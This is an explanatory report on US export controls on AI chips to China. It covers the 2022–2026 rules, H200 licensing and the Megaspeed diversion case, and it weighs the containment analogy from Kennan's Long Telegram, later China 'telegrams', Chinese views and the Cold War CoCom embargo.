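# US strategy toward China in AI competition: containment analogies and export controls

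## Background: chips, models and the US rules on exporting them

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2022 the US government has restricted the sale to China of the chips on which the most capable AI systems depend. Americans disagree about the purpose of the restriction. Some see it as part of a comprehensive strategy to keep China from leading in AI. They compare that strategy to containment, which the diplomat George Kennan proposed as a Cold War policy of blocking Soviet expansion until the Soviet system changed from within. Others want only to keep the best chips from China's armed forces. A third group would sell China all but the newest chips and count on its dependence on American suppliers. Much of the disagreement depends on technical and legal details, so this section begins with what the chips do.

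### Training and running a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training starts with random values. The computer takes a passage of text, uses the parameters to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word), measures how wrong the prediction was, and nudges every parameter in the direction that would have reduced the error. It does this over trillions of tokens. In later stages, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the computer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

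Training a model of the standard design with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, two per parameter to make each prediction and four to work out the corrections. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, which is well short of the largest models of 2026, would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's H200, the chip at the centre of the present dispute, performs at best about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second, so a single H200 would take about 190 years. Ten thousand of them would take about 17 days, assuming they run at 40 per cent of their peak speed because chips lose time waiting for data and for one another.

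Running a finished model takes far less computation per token than training it, about 2 × N operations, but a popular model has to produce tokens for millions of users at once. Models that work as agents on long tasks also use far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question. Memory matters as much as arithmetic. At two bytes each, 100 billion parameters fill 200 gigabytes, while an H200 holds 141, so one copy of the example model needs two chips. The chip must also read through the parameters repeatedly as it generates tokens, which is why AI chips come packaged with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory stacked in layers beside the processor.

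"Compute" means the processing power available for training and running models. A laboratory short of compute can train fewer and smaller models, try out fewer ideas and serve fewer customers. Better algorithms and data get more out of each chip, but the two sides disagree about how far these improvements can make up for a shortage of chips.

As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models are American: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, are Chinese and trail these American models by some months.

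### Who makes the chips

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the world's AI chips but owns no chip factories. It sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which prints the circuits onto silicon wafers and then joins the finished processors to their memory. The finest circuits require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands sells. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, supply most of the high-bandwidth memory, and Micron, an American firm, is the third-largest supplier. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in chip design, also depends on TSMC and the same memory makers.

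A stage that so few firms control is a chokepoint because any government with authority over those firms can deny the product to others. The United States has direct authority over only some of them. To restrict the others, it needs either cooperation from the Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments or a legal claim over goods that foreign companies make with American technology.

Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, designs the Ascend line of AI chips and is China's counterpart to Nvidia. SMIC, China's largest foundry, manufactures chips for Huawei. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship its extreme-ultraviolet machines to China, so SMIC uses older equipment that has to expose the same layer several times to draw comparably fine lines. The extra steps slow production and ruin more chips.

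### How an export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the legal basis for these rules. It lets the president control exports of "dual-use" goods, software and technology, those with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the regulations, decides on licences and investigates breaches. Congress set no limit on a chip's computing power in the Act and left nearly all the technical choices to the executive branch. The Act also exempts BIS from the usual requirement to take public comment before a rule takes effect. BIS can therefore issue an "interim final rule" that is binding immediately and collect comments later, as it did most recently in November 2026.

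An exporter first looks up the product on a control list, where advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090. The destination, the buyer or the buyer's intended use can each make a licence necessary. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters that, since November 2023, they have needed a licence to supply a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever its offices are. After the first sale, the rules also apply to later shipments between foreign countries and transfers within one. Under the foreign direct product rule, they apply to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment, so they can cover a chip made at TSMC's factory in Taiwan that never enters the United States.

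If the sale needs a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, which consults other departments. BIS publishes its licence review policy, so applicants know what to expect. "Presumption of denial" means that BIS normally refuses, and "case by case" means that it weighs each application.

The difference can be large, as the H200 shows. In January 2026 BIS moved that class of chip from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China. By 11 May it had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. These figures come from the House Foreign Affairs Committee and were reported by the Associated Press in *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Some 272,000 of the approved chips were for Alibaba, Tencent,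 Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all of which the Defense Department has identified as having ties to the Chinese military. A BIS spokesperson replied that applicants had to meet significant extra security requirements to qualify for case-by-case review. Approval does not mean the chips were delivered. Nvidia describes its shipments as limited, and in November it said that they had stopped.

BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled goods without a licence. According to *Scoop*, a report for the news site Axios (Curi and Caputo, 2026), Commerce leads the committee that decides on additions; State, Defense and Energy also sit on it, and Treasury advises when appropriate. Commerce can delay additions, and when the report was written, on 11 November, the department had not added a company in more than a year. The delay became public through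 the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and rents their computing power to Chinese firms. US investigators suspect it of diversion, the passing of legally exported goods to a forbidden buyer or country. Megaspeed says that it complies with the law. In an interview quoted in *Nvidia Scandal Sparks Trump Cabinet Split* (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had favoured listing Megaspeed for months, but "Commerce has the pen".

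### Chronology

- May 2019: BIS puts Huawei on the Entity List, and in 2020 extends the restriction to chips that foreign foundries make for Huawei with US equipment.
- 7 October 2022: BIS issues the first controls on selling advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China as a whole.
- October 2023: BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) widens the 2022 rule to catch chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just inside its limits.
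- December 2024: BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) brings in high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment.
- 15 January 2025: in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, extends chip licensing across the world and adds a control on the parameters of certain advanced models.
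- May 2025: the Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- 15 January 2026: BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opens the way for H200 sales to China.
- 19 November 2026: a rule on remote access, the use of chips in a data centre elsewhere, takes effect. It requires licences for chips in data centres that supply significant compute to Chinese companies.
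- 23 November 2026: Commerce adds Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List.

The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), finds a clear long-term trend of progressively expanding controls, "albeit in fits and starts". That describes the written rules better than it describes events between May 2025 and November 2026, when the administration dropped one rule without replacing it and then relaxed another. During that period, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report. The November rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, eighteen months after the government had stopped applying it.

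### Why official texts say "Super Intelligence"

BIS announced the November rule as a measure on "advanced super intelligence (SI) chips", which are the same AI chips as before. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Agencies must use the new term in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but existing rules, contracts and grants may keep the old one. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the order defines SI as whatever US law already defines as AI. The order also asks the president's science adviser to draft a new definition for Congress.

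Trump's stated reason, given at the United Nations a week earlier, was that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), described the order as an effort to rebrand the technology amid calls to rein in its development. The new name is easy to misread because researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far surpasses people at almost everything. The use of "SI" in a federal document does not mean that the systems it covers meet that description.

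### Who wants what in Washington

The positions below date from November and early December 2026. They come partly from unnamed officials with an interest in the outcome, and were given during a scandal. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after reports of an affair with a Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence suspects of spying for China. China denies the spying allegations.

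- The Commerce Department, under Howard Lutnick, runs the controls and has been the most reluctant to tighten them. Lutnick told Trump on 5 November that acting against suspected diverters "will start a trade war with China", according to sources of Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, a second Axios report.
- The Treasury, under Bessent, pressed for Megaspeed's listing and for the rule on remote access, but with that rule in place Bessent sees no need for further limits on sales of older Nvidia chips.
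- The National Security Council, under Marco Rubio, who is also Secretary of State, wants to stop diversion; it wrote the November rule together with the Treasury.
- The House Select Committee on China, under its Republican chair John Moolenaar, wants Commerce to close loopholes that Moolenaar says China has exploited for years.
- The chip makers Nvidia and AMD want permission to sell to China. Nvidia's argument is that sales of less powerful chips discourage China from developing its own and keep it dependent on the United States.
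- Among the AI laboratories, Anthropic wants the tightest controls, on the ground that the US has a limited time in which to use its lead in compute. Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, also backed action against diverters when Trump telephoned him on 5 November.

Anthropic's position depends on a forecast about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), by Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China, treats this forecast as central to the debate. If models soon build their successors without human help, and the first country to reach that point gains a decisive lead, then each month of delay in tightening controls is damaging. Huang and others who favour sales regard self-improvement as one more step in ordinary AI development. If they are right, the revenue and the hold on Chinese customers matter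 more.

BIS made the disagreement inside the government public. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release for the November rule, states in its first sentence that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an unusual way for an agency to introduce its own regulation. Commerce denies that Bessent confronted Lutnick over Megaspeed, as Axios reported. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) announced that Lutnick has agreed to answer questions from the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December.

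Trump makes the final decision, and he has not sided with either camp for long. According to Caputo and Curi's sources, he approved action against suspected diversion three times in 2026, in May, in August and on 5 November. As of 11 November, Commerce had carried out none of it. When asked about the split on 16 November, as he left for Asia and a meeting with Xi Jinping, he said that one camp wanted friendship with China, that the other wanted "a blowup", and that "they both are acceptable".

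## Containment: what Kennan proposed and whether it fits China

Americans who want one comprehensive strategy toward China often point to containment as proof that such a strategy can work. Kennan's original proposal was narrower than the policy later governments carried out under that name. It also depended on claims about why Soviet leaders were hostile, how strong they were and how they would behave under pressure. The case for containing China in AI depends on comparable claims being true of China.

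### Kennan's theory

In February 1946 the US ambassador to Moscow was away and Kennan was running the embassy from his sickbed when the Treasury Department asked why the Soviet government was rejecting the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. The historian Melvyn Leffler recounts in *Remembering George Kennan* (2006) that Kennan thought the question trivial but used it to explain Soviet behaviour as a whole. His reply became known as the Long Telegram.

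Kennan (1946) traced Soviet hostility to the insecurity of Russia's rulers. He wrote that they had always sensed their form of government was archaic and fragile, and that they feared what would happen if Russians learned the truth about life abroad. Marxism made this fear respectable and justified the dictatorship "without which they did not know how to rule". If he was right, American concessions could not remove the hostility, because the Soviet leadership needed an enemy for domestic reasons.

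Kennan nevertheless thought the United States could manage the problem without a general war. Soviet leaders, unlike Hitler, had no fixed plan and took no unnecessary risks. They ignored argument but were "highly sensitive to logic of force", so they usually withdrew when they met strong resistance. An opponent who had enough force and was clearly ready to use it would rarely need to. The Soviet Union was also far weaker than the West as a whole. Its system had been through only one change of leader, after Lenin's death, and the effects had shaken it for fifteen years.

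Much of Kennan's advice concerned America itself. He wanted the government to educate the public about the Soviet Union, solve problems at home and offer other nations a more attractive picture of the future than Moscow did. He ended by warning that the greatest danger was that Americans would become like their opponents.

The word "containment" reached the public a year later. After Kennan spoke at a private meeting in January 1947, the journal *Foreign Affairs* commissioned an article from him. He signed it "X" because he still worked for the State Department, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *George Kennan and the Long Telegram* explains. In *The Sources of Soviet Conduct*, Kennan (1947) attributed the character of Soviet power to "ideology and circumstances". This time he also described how the policy would end, predicting in a passage Leffler quotes that sustained pressure would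 promote "either the break-up or the gradual mellowing of Soviet power". The United States could add to the strain, but the change would come from inside the Soviet system. Neither text proposed a programme of technology denial. The United States and its allies organised that separately from 1949, through CoCom, their joint committee on exports to the Soviet bloc.

Leffler finds brilliant insights in the telegram but also "glaring omissions". Kennan did not define or rank American interests. He treated Soviet fears as neurotic less than a year after a war that had killed 27 million Soviet people, when Stalin was preoccupied with the revival of Germany. Leffler thinks this simplicity helped make the telegram popular, because officials who believed Soviet fears were irrational had no need to look for compromises. Later writers who imitate Kennan's method by attributing a rival's conduct entirely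 to internal causes also risk overlooking how the rival will react to American policy.

### Key points or everywhere

The "X" article called for counter-force "at every point" where the Soviets encroached on a peaceful world. Kennan came to regret those words, which suggested military resistance all over the globe. As director of the State Department's new Policy Planning Staff from 1947 to 1949, he worked out a more selective policy. He saw the Soviet threat as political and ideological, so he gave priority to rebuilding Western Europe, western Germany and Japan to stop Moscow from gaining a preponderance of power in Eurasia. It is less clear whether he already meant this in 1947, and a reader at the time could reasonably have taken "at every point" literally. Wright, in *Mr. "X" and Containment*, counts the article among the most controversial documents of the Cold War.

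Paul Nitze, Kennan's successor at Policy Planning, led the drafting of a much broader version of containment in 1950. The National Security Council's *NSC 68* shares the final aim of Kennan's article, a fundamental change in the Soviet system, preferably through forces inside Soviet society. Nitze's group disagreed with Kennan about where the United States had to resist Soviet expansion. "A defeat of free institutions anywhere is a defeat everywhere," they wrote, which made every part of the world important. Their view prevailed because the Korean War broke out that summer. Teaching American History's *NSC 68* records that the military budget request was under $13 billion in the spring of 1950 and that the figure for 1951 exceeded $60 billion.

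The historian John Lewis Gaddis gave the two approaches the names scholars still use, and he revisited them in an essay for the Hoover Institution about a decade after the Cold War ended. In "asymmetrical" containment, a government assumes that its means are limited, so it separates vital interests from peripheral ones and confronts its adversary at times and places of its own choosing. In "symmetrical" containment, it assumes that its means can grow and answers aggression wherever it occurs. The asymmetrical approach can leave a place undefended that suddenly becomes important, as South Korea did in 1950. The symmetrical approach gives up the initiative, as in Vietnam, where the enemy controlled the nature and extent of the war throughout. Gaddis did not intend the distinction as a general theory. He noted that Ronald Reagan expanded American means but still chose where to compete.

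American chip policy combines asymmetrical containment with something closer to Nitze's approach. Keeping extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines out of China is asymmetrical because one product from one Dutch company holds back a whole industry. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which extended chip licensing across the world, was closer to Nitze's approach. A regulator who closes one loophole after another also faces something like the problem Gaddis saw in Vietnam, because the other side chooses where the next contest takes place, whether that is a redesigned chip, a reseller in Singapore or a rented data centre. The stakes of a mistake are far smaller, though, and BIS can rewrite a rule in months.

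Nitze's paper, NSC-68, also has admirers in the field of AI. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, modeled its technology strategy on the paper's "purpose, clarity, and structure."

### The new telegrams

Several writers have tried to do for China what Kennan did for the Soviet Union. The most extreme example is *A long telegram for the 21st century*, which Michael Hochberg, a physicist and founder of chip companies, circulated in 2018 and published in 2024. His premise is that China is already at war with the United States, mainly by economic means. He says that technology and investment flow into China and do not come out again, and that no Chinese company is truly private. He wants the United States to stop China's economy from growing further and to destabilise its government.

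Hochberg's main economic proposal is to identify American goods that Chinese industry cannot replace, such as certain microchips, and ban their export "systematically and unpredictably", so that Chinese firms have no time to adjust. The US government would compensate the American suppliers. He is scornful of the export controls in force when he wrote, four years before the first general controls on AI chips. He considers them so complicated that they invite evasion and drive innovation abroad, and he would replace them with very simple bans. He also proposes green cards for every graduate of a top Chinese university, because he sees talented people as an asset China can lose.

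His other proposals include arming ethnic minorities in China, disrupting its food supply, blackmailing officials and repealing the American law against bribery overseas. Kennan's policy was very different. He did hope to add to the strains on Soviet power, but he expected to do so mostly by resisting Soviet expansion and running the West well. Bribery and blackmail are also close to what Kennan warned against in his final warning.

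The State Department's Policy Planning Staff, Kennan's old office, produced an official version in November 2020, *The Elements of the China Challenge*. The Hoover Institution's note on an interview with Peter Berkowitz, then the office's director, describes the paper as inspired by the Long Telegram. *The Elements of the China Challenge* attributes China's conduct to Marxism-Leninism combined with an extreme nationalism, and concludes that the Communist Party wants to remake world order around itself. It sets the United States ten tasks, beginning with constitutional government and prosperity at home and including military strength, a reformed system of alliances and the training of officials who know Chinese. It also leaves room for cooperation with Beijing on fair terms. The paper is closer to Kennan than Hochberg's is, but a government could complete most of the tasks without deciding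 which chips to sell.

The best-known of the group, the Atlantic Council's *The Longer Telegram* (2021), appeared two months later. Its anonymous author, a former senior official, argues that American strategy should focus on Xi Jinping and his inner circle. The author says that many senior members of the Communist Party resent Xi, and that all five leaders between Mao and Xi were able to work with the United States. The paper therefore recommends that Washington try to return China to its pre-2013 path and drop any talk of overthrowing the Party, which has 91 million members and would unite behind its leader. The proposed strategy includes a short list of enforceable "red lines", a longer list of interests that warrant retaliation, close coordination with allies, and preserving the West's collective economic and technological superiority.

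*The Longer Telegram*, an anonymous paper, rejects Kennan's doctrine for China on the ground that the whole doctrine assumed the Soviet Union would collapse. This overstates what Kennan wrote. In 1946 he said only that the permanence of the Soviet system was not assured, and in 1947 he named mellowing as an alternative to break-up. The paper's own goal, a Chinese leadership that decides its ambitions are not worth pursuing, is a form of mellowing. The paper's focus on Xi is harder to defend, because it also describes China's challenge as structural and as having emerged over two decades. If that is right, a successor to Xi might well continue much of his policy.

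By 2021, imitations of Kennan's Long Telegram were familiar enough for satire. *The Longest Telegram*, published in the magazine *War on the Rocks* under the name C. Lea Shea (a pun on "cliché"), calls China "at least a million times more dangerous" than all previous American enemies combined. Its list of strategic priorities includes the Strait of Malacca, the prime meridian and a moon of Saturn. It also jokes that, by a remarkable coincidence, the best template for the contest with China is the one everyone in Washington already knows, which is a fair criticism of the serious imitations.

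### How like the Soviet Union is China?

In 1967 Kennan said that containment had lost much of its rationale with Stalin's death and the quarrel between Moscow and Beijing, and he denied responsibility for attempts to apply it elsewhere. In his Hoover Institution essay, Gaddis also advised against copying the strategy, partly because containment had aimed at a single clear opponent, while the dangers after the Cold War were "multiple, murky, and potential". That reason is weaker now that China is a single, identifiable competitor in AI, but other differences remain that affect AI policy.

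The largest difference is economic. Kennan called the Soviets "by far the weaker force", and most Western estimates put peak Soviet output at two-fifths to three-fifths of America's. China's is about two-thirds of America's at market exchange rates and already larger after adjustment for local prices. Hochberg points out that with four times the population, China would have four times the economy if its people became as rich as Americans. Their average income is only about a sixth of the American one, but even slow progress toward it would change the balance. The United States therefore cannot plan on outspending China in AI until China gives up, and export controls will not hold for long if China can overcome them with money alone. Controls are most likely to work at stages such as advanced lithography, where China, despite its wealth, has so far been unable to buy or build a substitute.

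Trade matters almost as much. Kennan told Washington that it could be frank about the Soviet Union because "we have here no investments to guard, no actual trade to lose". American trade with the Soviet Union never rose much above $5 billion a year, whereas the United States and China exchanged more than $580 billion of goods in 2024. Every chip control now hurts some American businesses, which lobby against it, and China can withhold goods of its own in return. But the same trade also makes the controls effective, since a country that had never bought American chips would lose nothing if the United States stopped selling them.

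Hochberg would exploit this mutual dependence through surprise bans. In the Alexander Hamilton Society's *A Grand Strategy for the China Challenge* (2024), however, the Columbia student Lucas de Gamboa Canon argues that it rules out total containment, because neither the United States nor its allies would bear the cost and because trade gives both sides a reason to avoid war. He would confine decoupling to semiconductors and similar sectors with clear military uses. His position fits the chip dispute better, because a surprise export ban might do great damage once but also gives every other customer a reason to look for a non-American supplier.

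Allies had strong reasons of their own to join in containing the Soviet Union. Gaddis thinks American power met so little resistance partly because Washington tied containment to a wider common interest, and partly because the Soviet alternative was so brutal and incompetent. China is a less repellent business partner. *The Longer Telegram* acknowledges that China has become the main trading partner of most of America's major allies, and warns that they will not adopt a common position "out of the goodness of their hearts". This is a practical difficulty for AI policy because several chokepoints lie outside the United States. If the governments concerned do not share the American view of the danger, Washington must compensate them or fall back on the foreign direct product rule. Compulsion could still work for some years, but it would give foreign companies a motive to remove American technology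 from their products.

Analysts agree less about ideology. Kennan thought that Soviet leaders could accept no permanent settlement with the United States. The Atlantic Council's anonymous author sees a return to Marxism-Leninism under Xi, and Hochberg believes that China exports state capitalism as a rival ideology, along with the surveillance tools to enforce it. Canon puts more weight on the Party's wish to stay in power and on the memory of foreign domination. If Canon is closer to the truth, the United States may be able to strike bargains with Beijing over particular technologies that Kennan would have thought useless with Moscow. The contest in other countries would also depend less on doctrine than on whose AI is cheap and good. Export controls on American chips do not make China's existing open-weight models less attractive, so the United States would need to offer an alternative.

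The Soviet comparison is weakest on innovation. Drawing on the political scientist Aaron Friedberg, Gaddis argues that Americans' distrust of big government forced Cold War administrations to rely on private industry, producing a mixture of initiative from above and below that the Soviet Union's "exclusively top-down system" could not match. China has a powerful state, but it also has technology companies that compete hard with one another, as even Hochberg grants, and that have stayed close behind the American laboratories. Denying such a rival technology can at most delay it, and the value of the delay depends on how American laboratories and armed forces use the time. The comparison fits better for chipmaking equipment, where China still has no equivalent of ASML's machines. This is a reason to expect more from controls on that equipment than from attempts to keep ideas about AI from spreading.

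The last difference is over how the policy should end. Gaddis credits much of containment's staying power to both US parties agreeing on its goal, a changed Soviet Union, whatever they thought of the methods. There is no agreed goal for China. Hochberg wants the government to fall, the Atlantic Council paper wants China to return to the policies it had before Xi, and Canon wants Beijing to learn from repeated failure that its present conduct does not work. Canon has some evidence that pressure can moderate China. He cites the 1990s, when Washington strengthened its Asian alliances and Beijing adopted a policy of "peaceful rise", although China had other reasons for caution while it was poor and seeking entry to world markets.

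If internal change in China is unlikely or too slow to matter, chip controls have no natural end date, and their supporters need a different account of what they are waiting for. Some rely on the forecast about recursive self-improvement that underlies Anthropic's position. That is a coherent reason for denying China technology, but it differs from Kennan's reasoning. He believed that time favoured the West and counselled patience, whereas advocates of denial in AI are trying to win a race before their advantage runs out. If their forecast is wrong, Kennan's theory does not give them another justification for the controls.

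### Containment as seen from China

Chinese officials and scholars mostly regard these distinctions as unimportant. In *Seizing Core Technologies*, Segal (2019) surveyed their reactions to the first Trump administration's tariffs, investment limits and measures against the telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE. He found a widespread consensus that Washington was pursuing containment to slow China's rise in science and technology. Li Zheng, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, said that the United States saw technology as the "last barrier" against China's challenge. Zhou Xiaoming, a former diplomat, expected containment to become normal and to intensify. Most of the analysts attributed American policy to panic about relative decline, and rejected Washington's explanation that it was responding to industrial subsidies and stolen intellectual property.

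Chinese writers have extended the argument to AI. The state-run Global Times published an opinion column, *US ‘China AI threat’ narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (2025), after Washington added more than fifty Chinese organisations to its export control list. The column summed up American thinking as "China must not lead" and accused Washington of building a "technological iron curtain". Lü Xiang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told the paper that blockades would force Chinese companies to speed up their own research. Xi had already accused Western countries led by the United States of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" in March 2023.

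These are public statements, many of them from institutions that answer to the Party, and a foreign conspiracy is a convenient explanation for economic trouble at home. Kennan also wanted to stop the Soviet Union from expanding its power over other countries, while the Chinese critics use "containment" to mean holding down China's own development. The charge has some substance in their sense, since the chip controls are meant to limit the compute available to Chinese companies and Hochberg openly recommends stopping China's growth. It fits American policy as a whole much less well, because the same government approved H200 sales in 2026.

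Chinese leaders have still acted on their interpretation. In April 2018 Washington banned American companies from supplying ZTE, which had broken an agreement over illegal shipments to Iran. The ban threatened to destroy the company until the administration settled for a $1 billion fine. Within days of the ban, Xi described core technologies as "important instruments of the state", and he spoke repeatedly about self-reliance in the following months. Huawei stockpiled components and Alibaba set up a chip division. Segal estimated that Beijing had mobilised between $100 billion and $150 billion in public and private money for semiconductors over several years. Some of this would have happened anyway, since China's drive for technological independence goes back at least to a 2006 national plan.

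Segal also saw an effect on China's willingness to keep agreements. In 2015 Xi and President Obama had promised that their governments would not steal commercial secrets by hacking, and by 2018 security companies were again reporting Chinese intrusions. Segal thought one possible explanation was that Chinese officials saw little to gain from keeping the promise if they believed the United States had already decided to contain them.

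## CoCom: what Cold War technology denial achieved

The closest precedent for the chip controls is CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies kept strategic goods from the Soviet bloc and, for much of the Cold War, from China. It lasted more than forty years, so historians know a good deal about how it failed, but its achievements are harder to establish.

### A gentlemen's agreement

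CoCom was an informal arrangement without a treaty, which Wrubel (1989) calls a "gentlemen's agreement" in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*. Its secrecy shielded member governments from political opposition at home. Diplomats from the United States, Japan and most of the NATO countries met in Paris and kept three lists, covering atomic, military and dual-use goods. Adding or removing an item required unanimous agreement. A company that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc applied to its own government, which could approve the less sensitive goods itself. For the rest, the government had to ask CoCom for an exception, and any member could block the sale.

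CoCom did not penalize governments that ignored its rules. It had about a dozen permanent staff and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year. Member countries left enforcement to their own customs officers and police, and some took it more seriously than others. In 1987 the US Commerce Department had 488 people in its export licensing office, while Norway had six. Washington also controlled far more than its allies did. Only 124 of the 214 categories on the American list matched CoCom's. *Export Controls*, a 1979 report by congressional auditors at GAO, recorded the allies' irritation at slow American decisions and at what they considered American inflexibility.

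In 1976 a Pentagon task force under J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chip maker Texas Instruments, concluded that US export controls focused too much on products and too little on know-how. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology*, argued that taking a finished machine apart rarely reveals how to make another, while a country that learns the details of design and manufacturing can go on producing, and the seller cannot take that knowledge back. Bucy's group ranked seventeen ways of passing on technology, from complete factories and licences with long training at the top to brochures and trade exhibits at the bottom. It wanted strict control of know-how and of "keystone" equipment, the one special machine without which an otherwise ordinary production line cannot make a strategic product. It thought officials should approve most product sales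 quickly, and that the American control list was "still too long".

ASML's extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine is keystone equipment in this sense. An AI chip is a finished product, and a buyer does not learn how to make one by purchasing it. But the task force also wanted to restrict products with significant military uses of their own, so the argument for denying China the H200 must be based on what a buyer can do with its computing power.

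Washington followed only half of Bucy's advice. The Defense Department drew up an 800-page list of militarily critical technologies, and American officials pressed the allies to adopt similar controls. But by 1987 the list of products was still so long that many member governments thought CoCom could not enforce it.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

CoCom's best-known failure began when John Walker, who sold US Navy secrets to Moscow, revealed how accurately the Americans could track Soviet submarines by the noise of their propellers. The Soviet Union then sought Western machine tools that could cut quieter blades. In 1980 its trading organisation Tekmashimport approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese firm with an office in Moscow, which brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba Corporation. Toshiba Machine had refused such requests before but reconsidered after learning that French firms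 were selling the Soviets similar equipment, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025), a study of CoCom in the *Texas National Security Review*.

The parties signed five contracts in 1981. Toshiba Machine supplied four milling machines for $17.4 million. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (King's College London, 2014) describes each machine as two storeys high, more than 220 tonnes in weight and able to shape a propeller thirty feet across. CoCom's limit was two axes, but these machines could move along nine at once under computer control, which let them cut the complicated curves of a quiet blade. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, provided the controlling computers and the software.

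Both companies lied to get their licences. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry, MITI, that it was exporting a two-axis model to a civilian electricity project in Leningrad, and Kongsberg told its own government that its computers were for less capable machines. No Japanese official noticed that the machines shipped were not the ones on the permit. The shipped machines went to a naval shipyard in Leningrad, and engineers from Japan and Norway made six trips there to install them. Toshiba Machine later sold the Soviets four five-axis machines as well, disguised as drilling equipment.

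Accounts of the discovery differ. Japanese officials told reporters that the manager of Wako Koeki's Moscow office had tried to blackmail the companies and, when nobody paid, had written to CoCom in December 1985. Pentagon officials said they had pieced the story together from a series of clues. A Detroit newspaper made it public in April 1987.

The damage is just as uncertain. One Pentagon official estimated that the Soviets had gained seven to ten years in propeller development and that the United States would have to spend $25–30 billion to compensate. Senator Jesse Helms said that the distance at which NATO could hear a Soviet submarine had fallen from 200 miles to 10. King's College London found estimates of the harm to the US Navy ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion, which suggests that nobody knew. Soviet engineers had also made their own improvements. By June 1987 some American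 officials believed that the nine-axis machines had been for aircraft carriers and that the later, five-axis machines had cut the submarine propellers. The sales probably helped make the submarines quieter, but no one has shown by how much.

Members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn. Senator Jake Garn proposed banning all imports from Toshiba and Kongsberg, parent companies included, for two to five years. The Reagan administration opposed him, fearing that allies would retaliate or lose interest in CoCom. Large American companies that depended on Toshiba parts also opposed him, including Apple, whose desktop publishing system used a printer that only Toshiba made. The president argued in a statement that the real problem was weak national control systems (Reagan Library, 1987). In 1988 Congress passed a milder law than Garn had proposed. It banned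 imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years, but barred the two parent companies only from US government contracts.

By then the allies had acted. Japan stopped Toshiba Machine from exporting to the Soviet bloc for a year, lengthened prison sentences and set out to double its licensing staff. It also gave MITI explicit power to restrict exports on security grounds, as the National Academies recorded. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and prosecuted its manager. American pressure had worked, at least on the two governments whose companies had been caught. Norwegian investigators then found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* in the Los Angeles Times.

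### How much did the embargo slow the Soviet Union?

Lind and Mastanduno collect the main estimates. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control work and had served on Bucy's task force, judged that controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. The economist Philip Hanson concluded in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development because it caused delay. In 1982 the CIA reported that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in the military use of integrated circuits. The Pentagon later calculated, partly from documents from a KGB source, that the American lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to 4 to 6 years in the mid-1980s.

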